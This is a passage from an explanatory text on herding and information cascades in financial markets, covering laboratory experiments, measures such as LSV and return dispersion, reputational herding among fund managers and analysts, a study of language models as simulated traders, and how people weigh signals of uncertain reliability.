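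The professionals may have herded too little because they gave other people's trades too little weight. If a trader with a bad signal treats each purchase as having a likelihood ratio of 1.6 instead of 2.26, she values the share at 52 after two purchases. The price is 58, so she sells when she should buy. After a third purchase she values it at 64, just above the new price of 62, and joins the herd. Modestly underweighting other people's trades can therefore delay herding without preventing it.

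Professionals have done better in other markets. In *Trading by Professional Traders* (Cipriani, De Filippis and colleagues, 2020), groups of eight people traded an asset that paid a dividend of 50 or 150 in each of ten periods. In every period, six of the eight received a correct signal about the current dividend and two received a wrong one, so the group together had enough information to identify the dividend. Traders and portfolio managers kept the price close to the asset's value, while students produced price bubbles and made less use of each other's information. The students did as well as the traders on one reasoning test and slightly better on another. Cipriani and colleagues suggest that the traders had learned on the job, including how well their colleagues reason. Unlike in the 2009 experiment, participants could trade repeatedly and post their own offers, which may have given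 them more chances to use what they knew about markets.

### Herding when there are three possible values

Avery and Zemsky's simplest model rules out herding partly because the share has only two possible values. Adding a third changes the result, as it does in Chen's example of the village well. Park and Sabourian showed in 2011 that traders with a certain kind of signal can then have good reason to switch from selling to buying as the price rises.

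Suppose a bank's main rival has gone bankrupt. A share in the bank will be worth 100 if the bank wins the rival's customers, 50 if it carries on as before, and 0 if it turns out to have made the same mistakes. All three outcomes are equally likely at first, so the price is 50. One trader has a signal suggesting that the bankruptcy will matter a great deal, but probably for the worse. Her chance of getting this signal is 0.6 if the share is worth 0, 0.2 if it is worth 50, and 0.4 if it is worth 100. She therefore values the share at about 42 and should sell.

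Now suppose that heavy buying by others rules out the worst case. The price rises to 75, halfway between the two remaining values. The trader's signal is twice as likely when the share is worth 100 as when it is worth 50, so she now values the share at about 83 and should buy. Her signal is called U-shaped because it is more likely at both extremes than in the middle. A hill-shaped signal, which is most likely in the middle, can instead make it sensible to buy after the price falls or sell after it rises.

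In this model, traders herd if they switch from selling to buying after the price rises, or from buying to selling after it falls. They are not in a cascade, because they would have acted differently if they had received a different signal.

Park and Sgroi (2016), in *Herding and Contrarian Behavior in Financial Markets*, tested the idea with about 1,350 trades in six versions of a laboratory market. About 75 per cent of decisions matched the theory overall. The figure was 79 per cent for people whose signals simply pointed up or down, 65 per cent for those with hill-shaped signals and 45 per cent for those with U-shaped ones. People herded in only about 30 per cent of the cases where the theory predicted herding, but traded as contrarians in about 77 per cent of the cases where it predicted contrarian trading.

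A contrarian habit would explain both results, since it helps people choose correctly when contrarian trading is profitable and keeps them from doing so when herding is. But people with hill-shaped signals were also much more likely than others to trade as contrarians, and those with U-shaped signals were somewhat more likely to herd. Staying out was never the best choice in this market, and the link between U-shaped signals and herding was stronger among participants who never stayed out. This suggests that some people failed to herd when they should have because they found the task too hard.

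### Language models in the professionals' place

Hansen and Lee gave the 2009 task to four language models: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. Developers have since released more capable models. For each model, 32 simulated traders received instructions based on those given to the professionals, along with the history of trades and their own earlier decisions. They stated what they would do with each signal and why. The table shows how often they planned to follow whichever signal they received, and how often they planned to make the same trade regardless of the signal.

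| Situation and plan | Professionals | Claude 3.7 | Claude 3.5 | Llama 3 | Nova Pro | Average of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain news: follow signal | 46% | 71% | 37% | 98% | 38% | 61% |
| Certain news: same trade regardless | 19% | 18% | 18% | 2% | 0% | 9% |
| Event uncertainty: follow signal | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% | 97% |
| Event uncertainty: same trade regardless | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

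On average, the models followed their signals in 61 to 97 per cent of decisions, compared with 46 to 51 per cent for the professionals, and made cascade trades in 0 to 9 per cent. Hansen and Lee put the human rate of cascade trading at around 20 per cent. This matches the 19 per cent rate when news was certain, but not the 12 per cent rate under event uncertainty. When news was certain, two of the four models followed their signals less often than the professionals, though on one signal they often didn't trade at all instead of making the wrong trade.

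All the models' cascade trades were contrarian, and their written explanations suggest why. In nearly two thirds of the explanations, the model ignored earlier trades and worked out the share's value from its own signal alone, which gives 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one. At a price of 15.5, one simulated trader planned to buy even with a bad signal, because 30 is more than 15.5. But the price was low because others had sold, and given those sales and a bad signal, the share was worth only about 7. The same mistake explains why the models often did not trade. When the price was 30, a bad signal seemed to leave nothing to gain. Hansen and Lee acknowledge that a model's explanation may not describe how it reached its decision, but here the explanations fit the trades.

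The models' near-perfect record under event uncertainty is therefore misleading. Hansen and Lee call a decision rational if it follows the private signal, but herding would have been more profitable in 37 per cent of these decisions, and the models never herded. In one case, purchases outnumbered sales by three and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 received a bad signal, valued the share at 30 and planned to sell. Given the earlier trades, the share was worth 83 on average, so selling at 62 would have meant an average loss of 21. Hansen and Lee warn that the models rely too heavily on their private signals. When the price stayed at 50, the models also followed their signals more than 99 per cent of the time, although copying was often better.

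Hansen and Lee told the models in the prompt when herding was the best choice. Under event uncertainty, the models then herded in 47 per cent of decisions, although herding was best in 82 per cent. Their average expected profit per decision rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. Nova Pro still never herded. No real trader could have this information, so the result shows only that prompting can make models herd.

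The colours of the signals also affected the models' decisions. The original experiment used white for good and blue for bad. Using green for good and red for bad instead made little difference. But when red meant good and green meant bad, the share of decisions that followed the signal under event uncertainty fell from 99 to 51 per cent. Claude 3.5 bought on every bad signal and sold on every good one, as if it had kept the usual meanings of the colours. Llama 3 often bought on either signal. Claude 3.7 was largely unaffected, and Hansen and Lee suggest that the problem may shrink as models improve. They expect people to make similar mistakes, but nobody has tested this in the same market.

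### Would less copying make markets steadier?

Hansen and Lee think that traders who rely on such models could cause fewer price bubbles. In their revised paper, they simulated markets of 100 trades under event uncertainty. When every trader followed their own signal, the price quickly approached the share's true value. When every trader maximized expected profit, which sometimes meant herding, the typical error shrank faster, but the average error never reached zero because a few herds started from wrong signals and left the price far off. So the models' mistake of following their own signal when herding would be more profitable lowers the trader's own profit but helps everyone else, as it does when someone in the restaurant queue sticks to their own signal.

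However, each simulated trader in these experiments received an independent signal. If many firms use the same model to interpret the same news, they may all buy or sell at once without copying one another. This is called spurious herding. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, raised this concern in 2024, and Hansen and Lee deliberately leave it aside. A low rate of copying in their experiment is not evidence that such firms would trade differently from one another.

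## Do fund managers and analysts herd, and how can anyone tell?

In 1989 a pension fund manager called institutional investors "herding animals" because they watch the same indicators and listen to the same forecasts. This describes spurious herding, in which people act alike because they have the same information. To know whether managers also copy one another, we would have to know what each would have done without seeing the others' trades. Cipriani and Guarino point out in *Estimating a Structural Model of Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (2012) that nobody has data on traders' private information outside the laboratory.

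Economists have tried to get round this problem by counting how many managers buy the same share, measuring how closely share prices move together, and using a model to infer what signals traders probably had.

### Counting buyers and sellers

The most popular measure, often called LSV after its inventors' initials, comes from Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny (1992), in *The impact of institutional trading on stock prices*. For each share in each quarter, it is:

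herding measure = |*B*/(*B* + *S*) − *p*| − chance correction

*B* is the number of managers who increased their holding of the share, and *S* is the number who reduced theirs. The expected proportion of buyers, *p*, is the proportion of purchases among all the changes that managers made to their holdings that quarter. The chance correction is the average gap that luck would produce if every manager decided independently. If ten managers toss fair coins, the proportion of heads is on average 12 percentage points away from half, and if 100 do, it is 4 points away. When *p* is one half, a share with 7 buyers out of 10 scores about 0.08, and one with 70 out of 100 scores 0.16. If nobody herds, the scores average zero.

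Lakonishok and colleagues applied this measure to 341 managers of 769 American pension funds between 1985 and 1989. The average score was 0.027. If half of all changes in holdings had been purchases, that score would mean that 52.7 per cent of managers traded the average stock in one direction and 47.3 per cent in the other. The median was only 0.001. The researchers had expected more herding, because these managers competed for the same clients and the same firm assessed their performance.

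The herding score was 0.061 for the smallest fifth of companies and 0.016 for the largest fifth, which accounted for 84 per cent of trading by value. Managers have more reason to learn from each other's trades in small companies, where public information is scarce. But they may also independently sell the same losing shares in small companies before clients see their portfolios.

Traders can produce a positive score without copying one another. In an appendix to the 2014 version of their paper, Cipriani and Guarino calculated the score for an imaginary market in which informed traders know the truth and never copy. When a company has good news, the informed traders all buy its shares, so 63 per cent of orders for that share are purchases, against 51 per cent across the market. The score averages 0.048 over days with good news, bad news and no news, well above the pension managers' 0.027.

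The measure can also be too low. Suppose 20 of 100 managers copy one another into buying a share and the other 80 toss coins. About 60 managers buy, 10 more than the 50 expected by chance, so an accurate measure would give 0.10. LSV gives about 0.06, because it subtracts the average gap of 0.04 that luck would produce if all 100 tossed coins. It should subtract almost nothing, because once the copiers have pushed the total well above half, luck is almost as likely to narrow the gap as to widen it. *Why you should not use the LSV herding measure* (Jurkatis, 2022) reports simulations in which LSV missed between 20 and 100 per cent of the herding.

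Jurkatis also found that the score depends on how many people trade. In one simulation, the average score was 0.026 with 10 traders per share and 0.056 with 100, even though shares varied equally in how attractive they were to buyers. Fewer managers trade the shares of small companies, so this fault should have lowered those companies' scores, and it probably doesn't explain the higher scores that Lakonishok and colleagues found for them. Frey, Herbst and Walter (2012), in *Measuring Mutual Fund Herding*, also found LSV biased and proposed a replacement, but counting buyers and sellers can't distinguish managers who copy each other from managers who act on the same information.

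### Measuring how closely shares move together

Chang, Cheng and Khorana (2000), in *An examination of herd behavior in equity markets*, developed a test that needs only prices. If investors ignore the differences between companies and follow the market, the returns on individual shares should bunch around the market's return. The test starts by measuring the bunching each day:

dispersion = average of |return on a share − return on the market|

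Dispersion should grow with the size of the market's move even if nobody herds, because some shares react more strongly than others. Under the capital asset pricing model, a standard theory of share prices, each share's expected reaction is the market's move multiplied by a number called its beta. If two shares have betas of 0.5 and 1.5, a 2 per cent rise in the market lifts them by 1 and 3 per cent, so each is 1 point from the market. A 4 per cent rise puts each of them 2 points away. The next step is to fit this equation to the data:

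dispersion = γ₀ + γ₁ × |market return| + γ₂ × (market return)² + error

If dispersion grows in proportion to the market's move, γ₂ is zero. If investors herd when the market moves sharply, dispersion should grow less than proportionally, making γ₂ negative. Chang and colleagues found no herding in the United States or Hong Kong, partial evidence in Japan, and significant evidence in South Korea and Taiwan. In the markets with herding, news about the whole economy affected investors more than news about individual companies, so some of the herding they found may be spurious.

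Bohl, Branger and Trede showed in *The Case of Herding is Stronger than You Think* (2015) that a value of zero is also the wrong standard for a market without herding, because companies have news of their own. The table shows the average dispersion of the two shares when nobody herds, first without company news and then with company news that also moves each share up or down by 1 point at random.

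| Size of the market's move | 0% | 1% | 2% | 3% | 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersion without company news | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Dispersion with company news | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |

Company news determines dispersion on quiet days and matters little on turbulent ones, so without herding the curve bends upwards and γ₂ should be positive. Mild herding could flatten the curve until γ₂ is zero, and a researcher using the original test would then conclude that nobody herded. Bohl and colleagues found no herding in the shares of large American companies in the S&P 500 between 2008 and 2013 with the original test, but clear evidence of it with a corrected one. Wang and Hudson (2022), in *Better Ways to Test for Herding*, used simpler corrections, such as leaving out quiet days, and found herding in many major markets where the original test finds none.

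The original test may also be weak for other reasons. Zhang (2024), in *Power of CSAD-Based Test on Herding Behaviour*, applied it to S&P 500 companies from 2016 to 2022 and found no herding. But Zhang estimated that the test had on average a 59 per cent chance of detecting an effect, below the 80 per cent minimum researchers usually want. This estimate is rough because it relies on the size of the effect in the same data.

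Correcting the standard does not solve the problem of shared information. *Herding, Momentum, and Reversal in China's A-Share Market* (Weng, 2026) applies both the LSV and dispersion measures to Chinese shares from 2015 to 2024. Signs of herding increased during major disruptions, when investors had both more news in common and more reason to copy one another. Weng acknowledges that neither measure identifies investors' motives.

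### Inferring the signals from a model

Cipriani and Guarino started instead from a theory of when copying others is worthwhile. They took a version of Avery and Zemsky's model of event uncertainty, in which only informed traders know whether there is news, and fitted it to every trade in the shares of one American company, Ashland, on 252 days in 1995.

The model treats busy days with mostly purchases as days of good news, busy days with mostly sales as days of bad news, and quiet days as days without news. Trading on quiet days indicates how often people trade for reasons unrelated to news. The balance and order of purchases and sales on busy days indicate how many traders are informed and how good their signals are. Cipriani and Guarino chose the parameter values that made the actual sequence of trades most probable.

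Cipriani and Guarino estimated that there was news on 28 per cent of days. On those days 42 per cent of traders were informed, and their signals were wrong 39 per cent of the time. From these estimates they calculated which signals an informed trader should ignore at each point in the day. In 30 per cent of trading periods some traders with bad signals should have bought, and in 37 per cent some with good signals should have sold. But usually this applied only to the weakest signals. On days with news, an average of 2 per cent of informed traders with bad signals would have bought and 4 per cent of those with good signals would have sold. On the most extreme day, 29 per cent of those with good signals would have sold. In the appendix, they report herding in a broadly similar share of trading periods for seven other companies.

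Ashland's score on the LSV measure of herding was over 0.04. It fell to 0.01 when Cipriani and Guarino recalculated it using their model's prediction of what traders would do without copying each other. If the model is right, shared information caused most of the clustering.

The model assumes, however, that informed traders reason perfectly, and it rules out contrarian trading. The finance professionals in Cipriani and Guarino's experiment seldom herded even when it was profitable. The Ashland estimates are therefore a better guide to how often herding would have been profitable than to how often it happened. There is some evidence that traders did herd. On good-news days, purchases made up 48 per cent of decisions when the model predicted herd buying, compared with 43 per cent overall. An investor who splits one large order into many small ones would also produce runs of purchases, but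 when Cipriani and Guarino let uninformed traders' decisions depend on the previous trade, their estimate of herding did not fall.

They also estimated that herding moved Ashland's price by an average of 4 per cent of the share's expected value. That is hard to believe for a share whose price had a daily standard deviation of 1 per cent. The figure probably depends on an assumption about how much news changes the share's value, which the method does not estimate.

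### When the platform records the copying

On copy-trading platforms such as eToro and ZuluTrade, users can automatically copy the trades of people at the top of a ranking. The platform's records show who copied whom, so nobody has to infer copying from clusters of trades. But they do not show what the copiers would otherwise have done, or whether the leaders were skilled. If 1,000 traders each have an even chance of beating the market each year, about 31 of them will beat it five years in a row by luck, and the ranking will put them at the top.

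In *Herding with leading traders*, Chmura, Le and Nguyen say there is still little evidence about how much people herd on these platforms. They built a laboratory version in which 216 students traded in groups of nine for 15 two-minute periods. Each share paid an average dividend of 16 units per period, so a share with ten payments left was worth 160, and everyone knew this. Some groups could see a ranking of who had gained most in the last period, with the prices each had offered.

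No one had private information about the share's value, so the leaders' prices were no evidence of it. Participants imitated them anyway, and some paid to see the ranking. The copying did not produce more price bubbles, and finance students copied less than others. But the finance students may have differed from the others in more than their training, and there were only six groups of each kind. In another experiment, Apesteguia, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2020) found that people took more risk when they saw how successful others had been, and more still when they could copy them directly. Copying may therefore harm the people who do it even if it does not distort prices.

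### Being wrong in company

A fund manager may copy other managers without believing that they know better. Hirshleifer and Teoh (2008), in *Thought and Behavior Contagion in Capital Markets*, define reputational herding as behaviour that converges because managers want to keep a good reputation with some observer. Scharfstein and Stein (1990) explained how this can happen even if the observers are perfectly rational.

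In one model, some managers are able and others are not, and no one, including the managers, knows who is able. Able managers receive informative signals and tend to make the same mistakes because they see the same real evidence. The other managers' signals are noise.

Suppose half of all managers are able. Able managers all receive the same signal, which is right 80 per cent of the time, while each of the others in effect tosses a coin. Tom decides first, and Maya follows. Clients see both decisions and later learn which were right. If they assume that both managers followed their own signals, they should judge Maya like this:

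| Outcome | Probability that Maya is able |
|---|---|
| Both were right | 65% |
| Maya was right and Tom was wrong | 53% |
| Both were wrong | 46% |
| Maya was wrong and Tom was right | 13% |

Tom buys a share, but Maya's signal is to stay out, and her signal is as likely to be right as his. If she stays out, her clients will put the chance that she is able at 53 per cent if she proves right and 13 per cent if she proves wrong, an average of 33 per cent. If she copies Tom and they take her purchase for her own judgement, the average will be about 56 per cent. Clients who realise that the second manager always copies will learn nothing from her purchase and will still give her a 50 per cent chance of being able, which is better for her than 33 per cent. With these clients, if she cared only about her reputation, she would go against Tom only when she was about 92 per cent sure that he was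 wrong.

Maya's incentive depends on able managers making the same mistakes. If their errors were independent, a manager who was wrong would have a 29 per cent chance of being able whether or not a colleague had made the same mistake.

Unlike someone in an information cascade, Maya may still believe her own signal is right. Copying makes sense for her career but is a disservice to clients, who would want her to act on her best judgement. Hirshleifer and Teoh note that concern for reputation and learning from others can also work together, because a person who wants to look like a good decision maker may rely on the information of earlier decision makers.

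Lakonishok and colleagues describe a related pressure on managers, whose clients can dismiss them after a few bad quarters, while cheap, unfashionable shares can take years to pay off. They also find that managers cluster more when trading shares in small companies. This fits Scharfstein and Stein's theory, since managers can avoid embarrassment by selling an obscure share when everyone else does, but don't need to justify keeping a well-known one like IBM. Learning from others' trades would produce the same pattern, however, so the finding does not show which motive is at work.

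### Do analysts follow the consensus or exaggerate their differences?

Analysts who forecast companies' earnings are easier to study than fund managers, because their forecasts are public and the companies later announce the true figures. Welch (2000) studied analysts' recommendations to buy or sell shares and found that when one analyst changed a recommendation, the next two tended to move in the same direction. The prevailing consensus also influenced analysts, but no more strongly when it later proved right. If they had been following the consensus because it contained good information, they should have followed it more closely in those cases.

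Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000) found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after inaccurate earnings forecasts. They were also more likely to lose them after bold forecasts, even after controlling for accuracy, and their forecasts stayed closer to the consensus. The theory of reputational herding predicts this pattern. However, inexperienced analysts probably also have weaker signals, which under Bayes' rule is another reason to stay closer to the consensus.

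Distance from the consensus is therefore a poor test of herding, because the consensus is evidence too. Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006) used a test that allows for this. An honest forecast should be too high about as often as it is too low, wherever the consensus is. Suppose the consensus for a company's earnings is $1.00 a share and an analyst's honest estimate, which already takes the consensus into account, is $1.10. An analyst who herds might publish $1.05, and earnings will then usually turn out higher than the forecast. One who exaggerates might publish $1.20, and earnings will usually turn out lower. Their statistic is:

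*S* = ½ × (probability that a forecast above the consensus is too high + probability that a forecast below it is too low)

*S* is the average of two probabilities, that a forecast above the consensus is too high and that one below it is too low. Honest forecasts give an *S* of ½, herding gives less and exaggeration gives more. Averaging the two probabilities protects the test from surprises that affect everyone. In a year of unexpectedly poor earnings, 70 per cent of forecasts above the consensus might be too high and only 30 per cent of those below it too low, but *S* would still be ½. Bernhardt and colleagues found that analysts exaggerate, issuing forecasts further from the consensus than their honest estimates.

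This is better evidence about earnings forecasts than how close they are to the consensus, and it makes widespread herding in them unlikely. It does not contradict Welch, who studied recommendations. It also does not show that analysts exaggerate on purpose, since people tend to give other people's estimates too little weight. Suppose an analyst's own research points to earnings of $1.20 a share and is as reliable as the consensus of $1.00. The best forecast is $1.10, but an analyst who gives the consensus a weight of 0.39, the average in experiments on advice, will unintentionally overshoot and publish $1.12.

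### Forecasts that stay too close to last month's figure

Forecasters may also be influenced by past figures. Campbell and Sharpe (2009) studied professional forecasts of monthly American economic statistics and asked if the consensus was too close to the values of recent months. Suppose forecasters give some weight, *w*, to the recent average and the rest to their best estimate of the new figure. The average surprise when the official figure comes out is then predictable:

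expected surprise = *w*/(1 − *w*) × (consensus forecast − recent average)

For example, if employment has been growing by 100,000 jobs a month, the best estimate for this month is 200,000 and *w* is 0.2, the consensus will be 180,000. Anyone who knows *w* can predict that the official figure will beat the consensus by about 20,000. Campbell and Sharpe found this bias in the consensus for a wide range of statistics.

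The consensus can have this bias even if every forecaster weighs the evidence correctly, because averaging forecasts gives too much weight to evidence the forecasters share. If the recent average is 100,000, the true figure is 200,000, and forecasters sensibly give equal weight to the recent average and to their own, equally reliable research, their forecasts will average about 150,000. Evidence that individuals anchor would therefore have to come from individual forecasts.

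Bond traders seem to allow for the bias, whatever its cause. Campbell and Sharpe found that bond yields responded to the unpredictable part of each surprise but not to the part that could be predicted from recent figures. In the employment example, a figure of 200,000 would beat the published consensus but should barely move yields, because traders already expected it.

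## How do people treat information whose reliability is unknown?

Bond traders can estimate how far economists' forecasts tend to miss from the record of past forecasts and official figures. Someone who hears that a local bank is in trouble usually has no such record, so to respond sensibly, they first have to guess how often people who pass on such news know the truth.

### What one report is worth

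Suppose a source knows the truth with probability *r* and otherwise tosses a coin and reports the result. If the claim is true, the source reports it with probability *r* + (1 − *r*)/2. If the claim is false, the source reports it only after an unlucky toss, with probability (1 − *r*)/2. Dividing the first probability by the second gives:

likelihood ratio of the report = (1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)

If *r* is 0.5, the ratio is 3, and a listener who began at 50 per cent should move to 75 per cent. The same listener should move to 55 per cent if *r* is 0.1 and to 95 per cent if it is 0.9.

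A listener who is unsure about *r* can use its average value when judging a single report. If *r* is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, its average is 0.5 and the ratio is again 3. Averaging the two ratios, 1.5 and 9, would incorrectly give 5.25.

Now suppose five people repeat the report. If each is a separate source with an *r* of 0.5, the odds are 3^5, or 243 to 1, and the listener should be 99.6 per cent sure. If all five heard it from the same person, the listener should still be only 75 per cent sure. Being 99.6 per cent sure in that case is an error called correlation neglect.

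Listeners usually can't tell whether a second report is independent or just repeats the first. Suppose there is an even chance of each. A repeater always agrees with the first report, while a separate source agrees with probability 3/4 if the claim is true and 1/4 if it is false. The second person therefore agrees 7/8 of the time if the claim is true and 5/8 if it is false, a ratio of 1.4. Agreement should raise belief from 75 per cent after the first report to 81 per cent, compared with 90 if the second source were certainly separate. A contradiction should lower belief to 50 per cent, just as it would if the source were certainly separate, because a repeater never contradicts the first report.

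### Too much weight on weak evidence, too little on strong

Most people don't apply this formula exactly, even when they have all the numbers. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, showed 500 people a card from one of two equally likely decks, one with more diamonds and the other with more spades. Participants knew how many cards of each suit were in each deck, and stated the probability that the card came from each. The precision of a card ranged from 0.505 to 0.953.

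Nearly everyone moved in the right direction, but the average response varied too little with the strength of the evidence. Participants treated very weak cards as more than twice as strong as they were, and very strong ones as about two thirds as strong. Here strength means the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Their average behaviour fitted this curve:

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

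The table applies the curve to sources that know the truth with probability *r*, starting from even odds.

| Probability that the source knows the truth | Correct belief after one report | Belief implied by the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 51% | 52% |
| 0.10 | 55% | 56% |
| 0.28 | 64% | 64% |
| 0.50 | 75% | 72% |
| 0.80 | 90% | 83% |
| 0.90 | 95% | 88% |

People give a signal too much weight when its precision is below about 0.64 and too little when it is above. Earlier experiments of this kind had mostly found underreaction, but according to Augenblick and colleagues, none that showed people one such signal had used a precision below 0.6, so they had largely missed the range where people overreact.

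Augenblick and colleagues explain the pattern by supposing that people see which way a piece of evidence points but have only a rough idea of its strength, so they shade their estimate towards a medium strength. Treating every source as average is reasonable for someone who can't tell good sources from bad ones, since it will be about right overall, but it means overreacting to gossip and underreacting to a good witness. The results support this account, because the effect was stronger in early rounds, among people whose answers were more erratic and among those who did worse on a short reasoning test. People rarely misjudged the few cards that gave no information, and 96 per cent of answers to those were exactly 50 per cent.

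Because the task with decks of 337 or 1,665 cards resembled a maths exam, the researchers also asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning as a game went on. Fans reacted too much to baskets in the first quarter, when a basket is weak evidence of the result, and too little in the fourth, when it is strong evidence.

They also looked for the same error in betting and financial markets, where nobody knows the correct probability. Their method uses the fact that people who update correctly should not, on average, change their minds more than they learn. If someone starts at 50 per cent, updates correctly and eventually finds out the truth, the squares of their changes of belief add up to 0.25 on average, whatever signals they receive. Suppose they receive one signal of precision 0.75 before finding out the truth. Moving to 75 per cent after a favourable signal is correct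 and gives an average total of 0.25. Jumping to 85 per cent raises the total to 0.32, because they have to make a larger correction when the signal is wrong. Moving only to 65 per cent lowers it to 0.22.

The beliefs implied by prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and news about it was weak, both in betting on about 260,000 sporting events and in roughly 20 years of prices for options on the S&P 500 share index. Close to the end, when news was strong, they moved too little in sports betting and did not move too much in options. This evidence is less direct than the experiments because prices also reflect traders' attitudes to risk. Still, it makes arithmetic mistakes by participants unlikely to be the only cause of the effect.

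The tendency to overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones has exceptions. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2024), people given the same information for two tasks underreacted when inferring the underlying state of affairs and overreacted when revising a forecast. In the model proposed in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, the tendency appears when people neglect one feature of the evidence but can break down when they neglect several at once.

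People also combine separate reports badly. The participants with the decks reacted less to several cards than to one card as strong as all of them combined. In *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, Piccione and Rubinstein note that people do not recognise how two weak signals of a rare event can together be strong evidence for it. Suppose one bank in a hundred is insolvent, and two independent sources each give a warning with a likelihood ratio of 10. Either warning alone raises the chance of insolvency to only 9 per cent, but the two together raise it to 50 per cent. Someone who averages the two impressions will stay at 9 per cent. The same listener may also count one rumour as five separate reports.

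### When people doubt their own reasoning

In April 2011, intelligence officers told Barack Obama that the probability of Osama bin Laden being in a compound in Pakistan was somewhere between 30 and 95 per cent. He replied that it was a coin toss. In a summary of their work, Enke and Graeber use his remark to illustrate how "50:50" can mean "I don't know", a habit they studied experimentally in *Cognitive Uncertainty* (2023).

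In one of the experiments, 500 people saw balls drawn from one of two bags and stated the probability that it was bag A. They then said how certain they were that the best possible answer lay within one percentage point of their own. They expressed some doubt about 93 per cent of their answers, and the more doubt they expressed, the closer their answers were to 50 per cent. When the correct answer was 90 per cent, the fitted results imply an average answer of 83 per cent from people with no doubt and 70 per cent from people who were only half sure. When it was 10 per cent, the averages were 27 and 31 per cent.

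Enke and Graeber tested whether doubt is simply a mark of careless participants, who would give poor answers anyway. They made some problems harder without changing the correct answers, for example by replacing the percentages with sums that participants had to work out. Doubt rose by 48 per cent and answers moved closer to 50 per cent, so difficulty seems to cause both.

Enke and Graeber's account agrees with that of Augenblick and colleagues about strong evidence but not about weak evidence. If listeners start at 50 per cent and are drawn back towards it, as Enke and Graeber propose, they will always underreact. If they are drawn towards a medium strength, as Augenblick and colleagues propose, they will overreact to weak reports. Enke and Graeber's experiment with bags of balls could not settle the question, because no ball had a precision below 0.65. Augenblick and colleagues used weaker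 signals and found overreaction. It was greater among people who were less certain of their answers, though that link was only of borderline statistical significance.

The difference may depend on whether people know which way the evidence points. Augenblick and colleagues expect people who are unsure of the direction to generally react too little. A card drawn from a deck has a clear direction, but a bank's announcement that it is perfectly sound may not, since some listeners will be reassured and others will wonder why the bank felt the need to say it.

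### When the precision itself is uncertain

In these experiments, participants could have calculated the precision of each signal. In an earlier experiment with 700 people, Enke and Graeber withheld the exact precision in some problems. Instead of learning that a ball had a precision of, say, 0.7, participants learned that a computer would pick the precision at random from between 0.6 and 0.8. The correct answer was the same because only the average matters, as in the example with *r*. But participants reported a third more doubt, and their answers moved closer to 50 per cent.

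*Learning from Unknown Information Sources* describes a laboratory experiment with sources whose accuracy might be high or low. Participants should have reacted as if the accuracy was medium, but they reacted less, especially to good news. Share prices showed a similar pattern after earnings forecasts from analysts with no forecasting record, whose accuracy was also uncertain.

People may react differently to good and bad news because those who dislike uncertainty assume the worst. Suppose a source is equally likely to be right 60 or 90 per cent of the time, and an investor starts at even odds that a company will do well. After good news the correct belief is 75 per cent, but an investor who assumes the worst will treat the source as 60 per cent reliable and move only to 60. After bad news the correct belief is 25 per cent, but the same investor will treat the source as 90 per cent reliable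 and drop to 10. Assuming the worst would, on its own, make people overreact to bad news. Participants underreacted to both kinds, so the explanation must also include a general insensitivity to sources of uncertain quality.

Augenblick and colleagues also ran a test like this, telling participants that the mix of suits in each deck had one of two possible values. Participants seemed to estimate the strength of the card under each value and average the two estimates. Done accurately, this would produce a slight overreaction. If *r* is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, for example, averaging the strengths gives a ratio of about 3.7 instead of 3. Experimental results on how people deal with an unknown precision are therefore still mixed, although underreaction is the more common finding.

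People may also know that someone is competent but not what information that person has seen. In the forecasting experiments of *Did You See What I Saw?*, participants chose one of two sources of information about an imaginary company and forecast its earnings. They then saw the forecast of a randomly picked participant, who might have chosen the same source or the other one. That forecast adds little information if both participants used the same source, and a lot if they used different ones. Participants tended to react too little to it, as people do with advice in general.

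### Hearing the same thing again

Repetition can make people believe a statement even when they have heard it from only one source. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. In a 1977 experiment by Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino, students attended three sessions, two weeks apart, and rated how likely plausible statements were to be true. Their ratings rose for statements repeated in every session, whether these were true or false, but not for statements that appeared only once.

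Repetition can make people more likely to believe a statement. The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to take in, and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth. Knowing the facts only partly protects people from this effect. In 2015 Lisa Fazio and colleagues reported that repetition raised belief even in false statements that participants knew enough to reject.

Outside the laboratory, familiarity can be weak evidence. If true claims are twice as likely as false ones to reach someone a second time, hearing a claim again doubles the odds that it is true. In these experiments, however, the researchers chose which statements to repeat without regard to whether they were true, so repetition gave no evidence and any rise in belief was an error. This error resembles counting one report several times, which listeners can avoid if they know that the people repeating it share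 a source. It is harder to correct because someone who finds a claim familiar may no longer remember where it came from.

### How far should people trust a rumour?

A rumour differs from a card drawn from a deck because the hearer doesn't know whether the person passing it on knew anything, and because the chance of hearing it depends on how many people already have. Banerjee (1993), in *The Economics of Rumours*, modelled what happens when everyone who hears such a rumour reasons correctly.

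Ohio State University's lecture notes on *The Economics of Rumours* set out three versions of a model in which an investment pays everyone the same return, either high or low. Investing costs some people nothing, so they always invest. It costs others a fixed amount that only the high return would cover. The first person sees the actual return, but the others learn only that someone before them invested. That person may have known the return, had no costs or copied somebody else.

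Suppose an investment returns 100 with probability 0.4 and 20 otherwise. One person in five can invest for free, and the rest must pay 60. Those who must pay should invest if the probability of the high return is at least one half.

In the first version, people find out that the investment exists only if the person before them invested. The first person always invests when the return is high and invests one time in five when it is low. The second person should therefore put the probability of the high return at 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2), or 77 per cent, and invest. Everyone after them should do the same, and the probability stays at 77 per cent however long the chain becomes. In 12 per cent of cases, the return is low but the first person invested because it cost nothing, and everyone who follows is misled.

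In the second version, everybody knows about the investment, knows their own place in the line and sees whether the person just before them invested. When the return is low, one person without costs is enough to start a run of investors, and the longer the line, the more likely it is to have included such a person. If person *t* has invested, the next one should believe that:

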